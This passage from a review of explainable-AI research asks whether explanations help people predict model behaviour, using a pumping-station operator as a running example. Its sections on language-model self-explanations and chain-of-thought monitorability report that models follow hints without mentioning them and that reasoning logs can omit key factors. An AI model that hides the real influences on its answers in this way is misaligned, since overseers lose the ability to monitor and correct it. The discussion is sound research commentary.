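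The margins of error are too wide to show that the other explanations are useless. A real gain of five points from anchors, for example, would fit these results. But an explanation that made the model transparent should have raised people's accuracy from 63% to nearly 100%, and no result in the table is close to that.

The difference between the two tests may matter more to the operator than the differences between methods. All five counterfactual estimates are positive and average about six points, while the forward estimates average about zero. Hase and Bansal suggest, for prototypes, that an explanation may help only when people can see it next to the case. Some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the 16 examples. If that explains the weaker forward results, an explanation of tonight's advice might help the operator tonight but do little to help her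 predict what the system will do next month.

One of the failures shows that an accurate explanation can still be no help. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. When three words were changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary", the rating became negative. The anchor for the original sentence was the single word "bittersweet", meaning that sentences like this one nearly always get a positive rating if they contain it. The altered sentence didn't contain it, so the anchor did not apply. LIME gave small weights to five words, including the three that changed, and nobody could have guessed from those weights that changing those three would reverse the rating. Of the 13 answers people gave to this item after seeing explanations, 7 were correct.

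Participants gave the combined explanation some of the highest ratings, but higher ratings were not detectably associated with more accurate predictions of the system's behavior.

### Rules or weights

Hase and Bansal's participants had to learn how the model worked from explanations of single outputs. It might be easier to learn one account of the whole model. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two such accounts. One was a list of weights to multiply by the input values and add up. The other was a small decision tree, a branching set of if-then rules that each compare one input with a threshold. Both were simple approximations of a neural network that used six measurements to sort either wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. A third group saw weights on some trials and rules on others.

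The researchers recruited 340 people online after turning away another 300 who failed a short test on how to read the screen and the explanations. Participants first predicted the network's output 40 times and learned the right answer after each prediction. They could see the explanation on only some of these trials.

People who could see the decision tree correctly predicted 78.7% of the outputs for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. When the tree was hidden, they predicted 63.9% for both. People who had learned the weights did about as well with the weights hidden as with them visible. For wine, they predicted 72.3% from memory, well ahead of people who had to remember the tree. For mushrooms, people did much better when they could see the tree than when they could see the weights, 78.7% against 65.6%. The researchers think this is partly because the mushroom data had less regular patterns,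 which a sum of weights captures badly.

In a preliminary study, researchers asked 24 students to think aloud. Students given weights often gave up on the arithmetic and remembered only which measurements counted strongly for or against. Students given a decision tree had to recall each threshold in order, and one compared a reading with 0.56 instead of 0.72. This suggests that a set of rules should be displayed on the operator's screen or wall, while she can remember roughly which measurements matter.

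In the second half of the experiment, participants had a harder task: changing one measurement so that the network would give the other output. For wine, people who had learned weights succeeded 43.6% of the time and people who had learned rules 26.8%. Bin Rawshan and colleagues then simulated the participants on a computer to look for the reasons. They estimated that people in the rules group repeated an earlier change on about 43% of trials, whether or not it suited the new case. The simulated participants also did better when they moved a measurement well past the tree's threshold. The tree only approximates the network, and the network's real threshold was often different. An operator who reads in such a tree that the limit is 7 mm/s could be surprised when the system still advises a stop at 6.9.

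The researchers picked the trials so that the tree or the weights agreed with the network 90% of the time. Someone who followed the explanation perfectly would have been right 90% of the time, but people with the explanation in view scored well below that. The experiment also doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because every group saw them at some point. The people who scored 63.9% from memory could also have learned from the dozens of the network's answers they had seen. Hase and Bansal dealt with this problem better by testing people before and after they saw explanations, although their sample was much smaller.

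### Predicting a system that acts

A film-review classifier gives one output per review, but a system that ran the pumping station by itself would make a long series of choices, each changing the situation for the next. Engineers often train such systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries out actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. The result is a policy, written π, that gives an action π(s) for every state s the agent may encounter. A supervisor might want to know both the agent's next action and what it is trying to achieve by morning.

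*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) defines separate tests for predicting an agent's next action, goal and sub-goal. In next-action prediction, people see a state and an explanation and pick the agent's action, π(s), from a list. At the station, the right answer might be "start pump 4". In goal prediction, researchers train several agents with different rewards and ask people which goal a given agent is pursuing, such as keeping the reservoir full at any cost or buying electricity when it is cheap. Sub-goal prediction falls between the two, with answers such as "fill the reservoir before the price goes up at seven".

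Each test has a weakness. People can often guess the next action without understanding anything, and when a task takes thousands of actions, knowing the next one is of little use. Goal prediction avoids this but requires several trained agents. Sub-goals are probably the most useful thing for a supervisor to know, but researchers have no agreed way to establish what an agent's sub-goal is, so they have to label sub-goals by hand. An explanation can also spoil the first two tests by stating the answer. Gyevnar and Towers did not try their tests on people, but their distinction between actions and goals helps in interpreting studies that did involve people.

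### Describing an agent without predicting it

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested how well the same people could describe a system and predict its choices. The researchers recruited 124 participants at Oregon State University who had never taken a course in AI and showed them an agent playing a simple war game. At each of 14 points in the game, the agent had to attack one of four objects on a map. Participants predicted its choice, then saw what it did, along with whichever explanation their group received.

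One group saw saliency maps, which highlighted the parts of the map that had most affected the agent's estimates. Another saw reward bars. An agent of this kind chooses the action a with the highest value Q(s, a), its estimate of all future reward if it takes action a in state s. The researchers had built the agent so that this value was a sum over six kinds of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or damage to friendly towns:

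$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Each bar showed one of the terms Q_c. The agent added up these terms to make its choice, so the bars showed part of its actual calculation rather than a post-hoc approximation. A third group saw both the maps and the bars, and a control group saw neither.

After the game, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions for four basic ideas. People who had seen both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the control group. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed a subtle flaw in the agent's estimates. The estimates included large penalties for hitting its own side, even for actions aimed at the enemy, as a leftover from random moves the agent had made in training.

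But the predictions did not improve. Accuracy varied with the situation, and no group showed signs of getting better over the 14 decisions. At some decisions, the agent's choice went against most people's intuitions, and no group did better than random guessing. At three others, the participants with both kinds of explanation did worst and the control group did best. In one of these, a control participant correctly expected the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health. Participants with both kinds of explanation tried to weigh everything they had seen, and some complained that they couldn't find the main factor. Their group also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

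The gap arises partly because the reward bars showed how the agent had valued its options in past situations. To predict the next choice in the same way, a participant would have had to estimate six numbers for each of four new options and compare the totals. A participant could know that the agent values friendly towns and still not know whether that would outweigh an enemy fort in the next choice.

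Anderson and colleagues point out that their situations differed a lot, so the effects of an explanation could have cancelled out across them. Fourteen decisions may also be too few to learn from. Still, a person who could explain this agent very well in an interview was not necessarily good at predicting what it would do next. This matters because an operator's employer might well test her understanding with an interview.

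### Showing people how the agent behaves

A developer could show people examples of an agent's behaviour, rather than give reasons for it, and let them draw their own conclusions. But most recordings show normal operation, and operators most need to predict what happens outside it. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, using an agent that had learned to find a goal in a small building with four rooms. The agent always started in the same room during training, and it usually failed when it started in one particular other room.

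Participants watched ten videos of the agent and then answered ten questions about what it would do from the unfamiliar room. One group saw randomly chosen videos of normal runs, and a second saw runs that included moments when the agent had strongly favoured one action. A third group saw runs in which the researchers first steered the agent to many different places in the building and then let it continue on its own.

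On the first task, people chose which of three videos showed what the agent would do next. There were only ten people in each group. Those who had seen the agent start from varied places were right 36.4% of the time, compared with 14.6% for those shown the favoured-action videos and 4% for those shown the random ones. The difference is statistically significant, but guessing would give 33.3%. So the varied videos did little more than stop people from being misled, while those who had watched normal runs were wrong almost every time. One wrong answer showed an agent that always succeeded, and Frost and colleagues noticed that many people assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere.

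In the second task, groups of 17 to 21 people predicted whether the agent would succeed or fail. The group that watched the varied videos scored 69% and the others scored 63% to 64%, a difference small enough to be chance.

A station's log has the same fault as the random videos, because it mostly covers ordinary nights. Recordings of simulated floods and sensor failures would give the operator something closer to what the third group saw. Frost and colleagues had an easier task, though, because they knew every place in the building that the agent could reach, while nobody can list every state of a waterworks.

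Another approach is to show states in which the agent would have acted differently. In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) argue that the closest such state should be the one the agent can reach in a few steps, rather than the one that looks most similar. Two positions on either side of a wall look nearly the same but may be a long walk apart. Their method searches sequences of actions from the current state for a short, reliable route to a state where the agent would choose a given alternative action.

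The researchers compared RACCER with an earlier method that generates altered states directly. They recruited 153 people and analysed the answers of the 121 who passed attention checks. In the game, an agent on a five-by-five grid tries to shoot a dragon. Participants studied ten states with explanations, then predicted the agent's action in ten new states without explanations. They were right 76.2% of the time with RACCER and 70.9% with the earlier method.

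That gap of about five points is statistically significant, but it doesn't show that either kind of explanation helped, because every group received explanations. The older method was also a weak comparison. In the researchers' own tests on this game, all of RACCER's altered states made the agent choose the stated action, but only 58% of the older method's did, so about four in ten of its explanations were false.

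The second part of the study came close to testing whether participants understood the agents' goals. They had seen one agent that took the cheapest route and one that took the fastest, and had to say which they would pick to save money and which to save time. The RACCER group was right 53% of the time and the other group 59%, which was not a significant difference. Both results are close to the 50% expected from guessing. Participants could predict three actions out of four but had hardly grasped what each agent was optimizing for. A supervisor with that kind of knowledge could predict an agent's next actions and still choose the wrong agent to run the pumps when electricity is expensive.

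### Why some gains are large

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) report much bigger effects in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. Their agents search a building for victims and clear rubble. The researchers train a decision tree to imitate an agent. To explain an action, they take the tree's path, the list of checks that led to that action, and have a language model rewrite it in ordinary prose.

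Twenty-nine participants watched part of a run, predicted the agent's next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were four times as high with the new explanations as with none. Someone who was right half the time without an explanation would be right 80% of the time with one of these. The new explanations did about as well as ones a human expert had written.

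The odds ratios were larger against the two other automatic methods, at 14 and 18. One of these methods gave the language model examples of the agent's behaviour instead of the tree's path, and the other printed the path in stock phrases. Since the ratio against no explanation was only 4, both methods seem to have made people worse at predicting than they were without any explanation, which partly accounts for the higher ratios. Someone who predicted correctly 50% of the time without an explanation would be right roughly 22% of the time with one of these methods and 18% with the other.

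The stock phrases did poorly even though they contained the same checks as the successful prose. The language model had turned a list of conditions into a statement of what the agent was trying to do. Once a reader knows that an agent is exploring every room before it touches any rubble, the next move is usually obvious. Readers were predicting the next action with the sub-goal already supplied, so this is a rather easy test of whether they understand the agent. That kind of explanation may still be exactly right for an operator's screen. The operator would be glad to read that the system is filling the reservoir before seven, and she wouldn't mind that this makes its next action easy to guess.

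A language model's explanation helps people predict what an agent will do only if the agent has a strategy that can be stated in a sentence. The researchers checked their explanations against data from agents that followed hand-written strategies, such as exploring first or rescuing first. A trained network that weighs hundreds of readings may have no such strategy, but the language model could still write a fluent sentence describing one. People would be unlikely to notice, since participants in the study couldn't reliably pick out false statements in the explanations. They also showed no clear preference for the language model's explanations over example-based ones, although the language model's were far better for prediction.

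Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations may not describe how the agent decides, since the tree only imitates it. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, much as people predict a dog's behaviour from a rough idea of what it wants. Their results support this for predicting the next move, but less well when the situation changes. The researchers also had GPT-4 predict the agent's next action from its own explanations. For the exploring and rescuing agents, it was right 80% to 95% of the time in five of six categories. In the sixth, where a rescuing agent was about to finish its current task, it was right only 40% of the time. The tree's path covers the checks behind the current action but often includes nothing about what comes next, so a better language model might not solve the problem.

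An explanation can also be a picture that comes close to giving the answer. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that makes coffee in a simple virtual world. Many agents learn a world model, which predicts what will happen after an action. The researchers added a world model that runs backwards and draws the situation in which the agent would have taken the action the user wanted.

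Singh and colleagues showed 70 people videos of an agent failing because somebody had moved, blocked or removed an object, and asked them to identify what had gone wrong from 16 possible answers. The control group of 33 saw the video and four snapshots. The other 37 also saw, beside each snapshot, a picture of what the agent would have needed to find. Singh and colleagues report that these pictures significantly increased people's understanding of the agent.

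With a missing object, however, a participant might find the answer by comparing the two pictures. That could be very useful to a technician after a failure, but it tests diagnosis, and someone who is good at it may still be unable to predict that moving the milk will stop the agent from making coffee. The researchers had also deliberately trained the agent too narrowly to cope with such changes, so that each failure had a single clear cause.

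All these agents operated in small environments with few possible actions, which makes their behaviour easier to explain and predict than it would be in a waterworks. The comparison groups were also fairly easy to outperform. They received either a rival explanation or none, and no study let them run the system on cases they chose themselves, which is the alternative Bilodeau and colleagues suggest.

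## Can a language model's account of its own reasoning predict its behaviour?

Suppose the pumping station's vendor replaces the shutdown model with a language model that reads the sensor values and the maintenance log and writes its advice in English. The operator can then ask why she should stop pump 2 and get a clear one-paragraph answer within seconds. Researchers call this kind of answer a self-explanation.

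A language model can write out its reasoning before its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, or justify the answer afterwards. The model generates text a piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text so far, so a chain of thought can affect the answer but a later justification can't. For this reason Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, expected chains of thought to reveal more about how a model reaches its answers. Researchers often call the later justifications "post-hoc", but the model writes them itself, whereas LIME and SHAP are separate programs.

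LIME and SHAP summarize measurements of the model, but a self-explanation doesn't measure anything. The model generates it like any other text, after training on many examples of people explaining human decisions. Vibration might appear in the explanation because it led to the advice, or because engineers usually mention it when they write about bearings.

A sentence can describe a joint effect that a bar chart of Shapley values splits between two bars. An example is "Stop the pump because temperature and vibration are both high; either alone would be acceptable." If that sentence is true of the model, the operator can expect the model to stop recommending a shutdown once the vibration settles, even if the temperature stays high.

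### What an account can leave out

Researchers can show, without looking inside a model, that its explanation of its own reasoning is incomplete. They ask the same question twice, adding a hint towards one of the answers the second time. At the pumping station, the hint might be a note in the log that the day shift suspects a bearing. If the model advises a stop only when the note is there, the note changed the advice, and an explanation that mentions only vibration is incomplete.

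*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) used this kind of test. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied it to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. As both titles suggest, a model can follow a hint without mentioning it. But reasoning models do seem better in this respect. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that they were significantly more likely than other models to mention hints that had influenced them.

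The test works only if the model follows the hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, note that newer models follow hints less and less, leaving researchers few cases to examine. They quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admitted it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

Explanations from newer models still sometimes leave out factors that affected the answer, even when nobody has planted a hint. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a car that will kill four men if it goes straight on and four women if it swerves. The model chose to go straight on and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Someone who had read the first explanation would have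 wrongly predicted that the model would go straight on again.

A single pair of answers is weak evidence, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, argues that tests of faithfulness should account for this variation. In this case Claude Opus 4.5 behaved in much the same way on the same dilemma, so chance is a less likely explanation. The paper also cites evidence that asking a model to explain itself can make its answers worse. An operator who turns explanations on may therefore get different advice than she would without them.

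Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that the faithfulness of these accounts depended heavily on the model and the task, and concluded that people cannot generally trust them. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a more direct test of chains of thought, in which researchers cut a Claude model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. If the answer stays the same despite the mistakes, the model probably didn't depend on that reasoning.

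### Predicting the next answer

An incomplete account can still help somebody predict the next answer, just as a rough rule about vibration can match a neural network's advice on most nights. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 yes/no questions, collecting their explanations, and then asking follow-up questions whose answers the explanations implied. When asked whether it is hard to find a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered no.

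People recruited online used each explanation to infer how the model would answer follow-up questions. For GPT-4, their inferences matched the model's actual answers 81% of the time with chains of thought and 84% with justifications. For GPT-3.5, the figure was about 77% with either. Guessing would give 50%. These figures exclude the questions to which the explanation implied no answer, about four in ten of those generated.

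Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible the explanations were. Plausibility had almost no correlation with how well an explanation predicted the model's answers (0.012, where 1 would be a perfect match). So the operator can't judge an explanation's usefulness by how convincing it sounds.

Nobody in that study made predictions without an explanation, so some of the 80% may be what anyone would have guessed without one. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added that comparison. They took questions from the same collection, StrategyQA, which contains short puzzles such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and prepared seven kinds of follow-up. Language models wrote three kinds freely. The other four made a controlled change to the question, such as replacing a key word with a near synonym, turning "all" into "some", adding a relevant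 fact, or adding an "if" clause that reversed a condition. A judge saw the original question and the model's answer, predicted the model's answer to the follow-up, and then predicted it again after seeing the model's explanation.

The explanations made language models much more accurate as judges. The accuracy of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, rose by an average of 30 percentage points with chains of thought and 32 with justifications. The stronger judge, GPT-4.1, gained 15 and 16 points respectively. Chains of thought had no advantage over justifications for either judge, which agrees with what Chen and colleagues found.

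The scoring makes these gains look larger than they are. A judge could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted that as a wrong answer. When the weaker judge read GPT-4's chains of thought and follow-ups written by GPT-4, its accuracy rose from 48% to 81%. But the share of questions it attempted also rose, from 57% to 91%, and its accuracy on those questions rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin instead of declining, its accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, half the reported gain.

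Hong and Roth recruited 28 students, most of whom used language models regularly, to predict GPT-4's answers, and they had to guess every time. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them. The difference, about 15 correct answers out of 700, could be due to chance or practice, since everyone made predictions without explanations first. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

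The volunteers' comments suggest why the gain was so small. They predicted well when an explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, but had no basis for a prediction when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered. Some explanations also led people to change a right prediction to a wrong one. One volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly predicted how the model would answer a question about police officers.

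Given these results, the judges' gains are not a sound estimate of what an operator would gain. On the questions that people had also answered, the judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, when random guessing would produce 50% agreement. The judges also tended to repeat the model's first answer. When GPT-4's first answer was wrong, its explanations reduced this repetition by 20 to 30 points on the freely written follow-ups, but by much less, if at all, on the controlled ones. Part of the benefit therefore came from correcting this tendency, and a person without it would have less to gain.

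### Predictions about tables of facts

Mayne and colleagues ran a larger test, closer to the operator's situation, on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the cases were short lists of facts about a patient, an employee or a bank customer. Each model gave a yes/no answer, such as whether the patient had heart disease, and explained it. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a second, real case that differed from the first in at most two facts. Their task was much like predicting what the operator's system will advise at six o'clock, when the load has risen and the vibration has settled.

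The researchers express the benefit as a share of the improvement that was possible. If A is the predictors' accuracy, the share is

$$\frac{A_{\text{with explanation}} - A_{\text{without explanation}}}{1 - A_{\text{without explanation}}}$$

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of about 9.6 points out of a possible 27.5, or 35%. Explanations from all 18 models improved accuracy, by 4 to 11 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible gain.

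Those are averages, and the benefit varied by subject. It was 43% of the maximum for diabetes but 6% for moral dilemmas, where several models' explanations made the predictions worse. In an experiment with one model, the benefit also shrank as the second case became less like the first. If the same holds for the operator's system, an explanation of tonight's advice would help least on an unusual night, when the operator most needs to know what to expect.

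In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, but their definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before reading them, so some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway. An operator would still have no obvious way to recognize such a case at the time.

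The predictors in this study erred in the opposite direction from Hong and Roth's judges. Without an explanation, they predicted too often that the answer would change. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, and explanations cut this error rate by a third to a half. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12. An operator with months of experience would probably also predict fairly well without explanations and gain less from them, but the experiment included no people.

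### Does the model know something about itself?

Explanations could help even if they reveal little about the model that wrote them, because a reader can learn a lot about a question from a good argument for an answer, and so about how any competent model would answer a similar question. Mayne and colleagues checked this by swapping in explanations from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. The benefit fell from 35.9% to 31.7% of the maximum for the GPT-5 models, and by 2 to 3 percentage points for the four other families.

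The difference is statistically significant in every family, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models know something about their own workings that an outside observer doesn't. They may be right, but around nine-tenths of the benefit remained after the swap, so a different model could have supplied most of the information that helped the predictors.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), a second study by Hong and Roth, supports the same conclusion. It also compared self-explanations with attributions computed from outside the model. Three small open models answered questions about a Wikipedia passage. An attribution program altered parts of the passage to identify which had most affected the answer, and the researchers put the result into a sentence. GPT-5-mini then predicted how the model would answer another question about the same passage. The table shows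 the change in the share of exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, compared with no explanation.

| What the judge saw | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
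| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Here chains of thought did far better than justifications, unlike in the January study. For one family of models, Mayne and colleagues even found that chains of thought helped the predictors less than the explanations written for users, despite being about five times as long. Chains of thought probably did better in the June study because both questions were about the same passage. In one example, the chain of thought gave the judge useful information about the passage but rather little about the model. The second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, and the judge correctly changed its prediction from a date to "no answer".

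When Hong and Roth gave the judge Llama's chains of thought to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was 18.2 points, about three-quarters of the 24.0-point gain for Llama itself. So a chain of thought can be very useful for prediction without being a faithful record of one model's reasoning. But information about the task doesn't help predict a model's peculiarities, so an explanation that any model could have written won't reveal a weakness that only the pump system has.

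Quoting the sentence that mattered most to the answer helped the judge much more than a justification did, but rewriting that attribution in smoother prose removed most of the benefit. If the same holds for people, showing an operator the relevant entry from the maintenance log might help her more than a well-written paragraph about it.

### From short questions to a night shift

All these studies asked for one short answer at a time, but a language model that ran the pumps overnight would take a long series of actions. If the operator could predict each action with 82% accuracy, about what the predictors achieved for GPT-5.2, and her errors were independent, she would get ten actions in a row right only about 14% of the time. Her errors might well be correlated, because an explanation that made the goal clear could help her predict all ten. None of these studies tested this, and Chen et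 al. and Mayne et al. both leave even the prediction of longer written answers to future work.

The models tested also differ from those an operator would use now. Chen and colleagues' study and Hong and Roth's January study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the June study used models small enough to run on a single good graphics card. The newest models that Mayne and colleagues tested date from late 2025. Newer models may not give more useful accounts. Explanations improved with size among the smaller open models but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones, and letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2 reason for longer made little or no difference.

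For long tasks, many researchers care less about predicting each answer than about monitorability, which is how well someone reading a model's chain of thought can detect what the model is doing, especially when it is doing something wrong. Monitorability differs from faithfulness. *Lie to Me* cites work showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because its reasoning leaves out key factors. For example, every line in a log of the night's reasoning could be accurate while the log omits the fact that the system had stopped checking one of its sensors.

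Monitorability can also get worse from one model to the next. According to eWeek's article *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for that model reports a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with GPT-5.6. If a vendor moved the pump system to a more capable model, the operator could therefore get better advice but a less informative account of the reasoning behind it.

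## What becomes of explanations when the system keeps learning?

In the prediction studies described so far, the model stayed the same while people learned about it. A real operator may spend a winter learning how her system behaves, and the vendor may then retrain it in spring. A decision tree from January may no longer describe the running model. A chart computed from the new model may be correct but not show her that the model has changed, or which of the things she learned no longer hold.

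Making a new tree after each update deals with the outdated tree but not with her outdated expectations.

### Explanations that go out of date

LIME and SHAP run the current model each time they produce a chart, so the chart on the operator's screen normally describes the current version. Explanations go out of date when people keep them, as with the tree on the wall, a rule copied into the training manual or a chart in last year's incident report.

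A new chart can also rely on old data, because SHAP values depend on a background dataset that the vendor may have chosen years ago. If the motors normally run hotter now than they did then, the chart may attribute part of the score to temperature even on an ordinary night, and the operator may mistake this for a sign of trouble.

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, measured how much a saved explanation loses when a new model replaces the original. The data were financial transactions, some fraudulent, with 376 inputs each. Ozechi trained the original model on the earliest 60% and divided the rest into four later periods of 59,054 transactions each. In every later period, more than half of the inputs were distributed differently than before, but tests found no change in how the inputs related to fraud. This drift is fairly mild, like a hot summer at the pumping station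 in which bearings still fail for the same reasons.

The model was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and flags a record as suspicious if it ends up alone after only a few splits. The explanation method, ExIFFI, follows a record through the splits and adds points to the score of the input used at each one. A split that leaves the record in a group of 5 out of 100 adds 20 points, and one that leaves it in a group of 50 adds only 2.

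To test an explanation, Ozechi replaced the values of its five top inputs with typical ones and measured the relative change in the model's score:

$$\frac{|s(x') - s(x)|}{|s(x)|}$$

Here x is the original record, x′ the altered one and s the score. If those five inputs matter to the model, the change in score should be large. Ozechi applied this test to models retrained on later data, first using the five inputs from the new model's explanation, then the five from the original model's, then five random ones.

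| Change in the new model's score | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New explanation | 3.6% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Old explanation | 2.7% | 2.9% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Random inputs | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.21% |
| Old as a share of new | 75% | 72% | 77% | 72% |

The old explanations were consistently less faithful to the new models than new explanations were, but the gap didn't widen over the four periods, and the old explanations still did far better than random inputs. An operator who still uses an old explanation might find this somewhat reassuring. However, even the new explanations changed the score by only about 4%. The original model's top five inputs held 18% or less of the total importance, so even an up-to-date chart of those five would leave out most of what that model used.

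A reader trained in statistics might reasonably not read much into the steadiness of the gap. Ozechi's methods section describes training each new model on one later period alone, but the test of old explanations used models trained on all the data up to that period. If those data included the original training set, it made up about 86% of the first new model's data and 60% of the last one's. A model trained only on recent data might have less in common with the old explanations.

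The other reason is that an isolation forest involves a lot of randomness. Two forests trained on the same data would also give somewhat different explanations, and Ozechi doesn't report how different. Some of the gap may therefore come simply from training a second model, which would explain why the gap was there from the start and didn't grow.

Ozechi also warns that a model can continue to perform well while its explanations get worse, and recommends monitoring the two separately. The advice is sensible, but the study contains no example of such a case. The original model's F1 score, which combines missed frauds and false alarms into one measure, fell by about a quarter, from 0.27 to 0.20, while the faithfulness of its explanations fell by only 9%. An operator monitoring the model's performance would therefore have noticed a problem first. Part of the fall in faithfulness may just mean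 that importance had spread over more inputs, leaving less for the top five.

This single-author preprint tests one explanation method on one type of model and one dataset, with no human participants. The effect of a 25% loss of faithfulness on an operator's decisions is unknown.

Neural networks pose a similar problem. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) tests how attributions from simple gradients, smoothed gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP change when the training data shift. The researchers compared fine-tuning, which continues training the existing network, with retraining from scratch. The retrained network started with the same random parameters as the original, because earlier work had shown that a different random start alone can change the attributions.

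Explanations were more stable when the model was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and when it had low curvature, meaning that the slope of its output changes only gradually as the inputs change. With these settings held equal, retraining from scratch still changed the network's parameters much more than fine-tuning did. So a vendor has some control over how quickly old explanations lose their value. But stability is only good if the model should stay roughly the same. If the station fits a new vibration sensor that reads 2 mm/s too high, the model should change how it uses vibration, and an unchanged chart would be a bad sign.

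For systems that act, engineers have proposed keeping a separate model just for explanations. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (Schwammberger and Klös, 2022) describes one that links each action to the events that can cause it, and may also simulate ahead to answer questions such as "What happens if ...?" Engineers would extract this model from the system's formal design. In the paper's example, an autonomous car may enter a crossing only if its path is free and it has the highest priority, so these conditions become the reasons for entering. Engineers would then hide details a particular kind of user doesn't need and add background the design leaves out, such as the traffic rule behind a braking manoeuvre.

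This would suit the operator very well, since she mostly wants answers to "what if" questions. But if the system learns something new, a simulation of its old behaviour will give her wrong answers that look as certain as the earlier ones. Schwammberger and Klös accept that the explanation model may need updating while the system runs, and include this as the last phase of their process, though they haven't implemented any of it. Updating the model is hard because the original design contains nothing about what the system learned later, so somebody would have to work that out from the system's behaviour.

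### What a new explanation leaves out

Suppose the vendor retrains the station's model and it becomes identical to the neighbouring station's. The new model produces the same chart as the old one when both readings are high, but it also advises a stop when only the temperature is high.

On the first night after the update, both readings are high. The system advises a stop, and the chart looks the same as it would have before the update, so the operator has every reason to think that nothing has changed. A few nights later, the motor is hot but the vibration is normal. The new model advises a stop, although the old one would have let the pump run. The chart correctly attributes the whole rise in the score, from 0.2 to 0.8, to temperature, but it doesn't show the operator that the same readings would not have led to a stop a week earlier.

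This is an example of update opacity. By Hatherley's definition, even experts who inspect a model can't say why, in general, the current version gives output y for input x when the previous version gave z. He argues that post-hoc explanations can't reduce this opacity because each one covers only the current version.

That conclusion is slightly too strong. If the operator had kept last week's chart for a hot motor with normal vibration, she could have compared it with the current one and seen that temperature now counts for 0.6 instead of 0.3. But she would have needed an old chart for the same readings, and the comparison would have misled her on the night when both readings were high.

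An update also makes it harder for the operator to settle a disagreement with the system. Besides weighing her own judgement against the system's, she now has to decide whether the new version is right where it contradicts the old one. According to a theory called computational reliabilism, she is justified in accepting the output of whichever source is demonstrably more reliable. Hatherley replies that which source is more reliable depends on what one measures. A diagnostic system may beat doctors across the whole population but not for patients with a particular disease. Similarly, a new version of a model could be better than the old one over a year of pump readings but worse for pump 2.

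Hatherley considers the objection that it might be a double standard to demand more from a machine than from people. Human experts also change their minds without telling anyone, and medical guidelines change without every doctor learning the reasons. He answers that unexplained changes cause trouble among people too. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, frequent changes in advice on protective equipment left many doctors confused and distrustful. He adds that a person can answer questions about a change of advice, that small updates can drastically alter a machine's outputs, and that one system may affect far more decisions than one expert.

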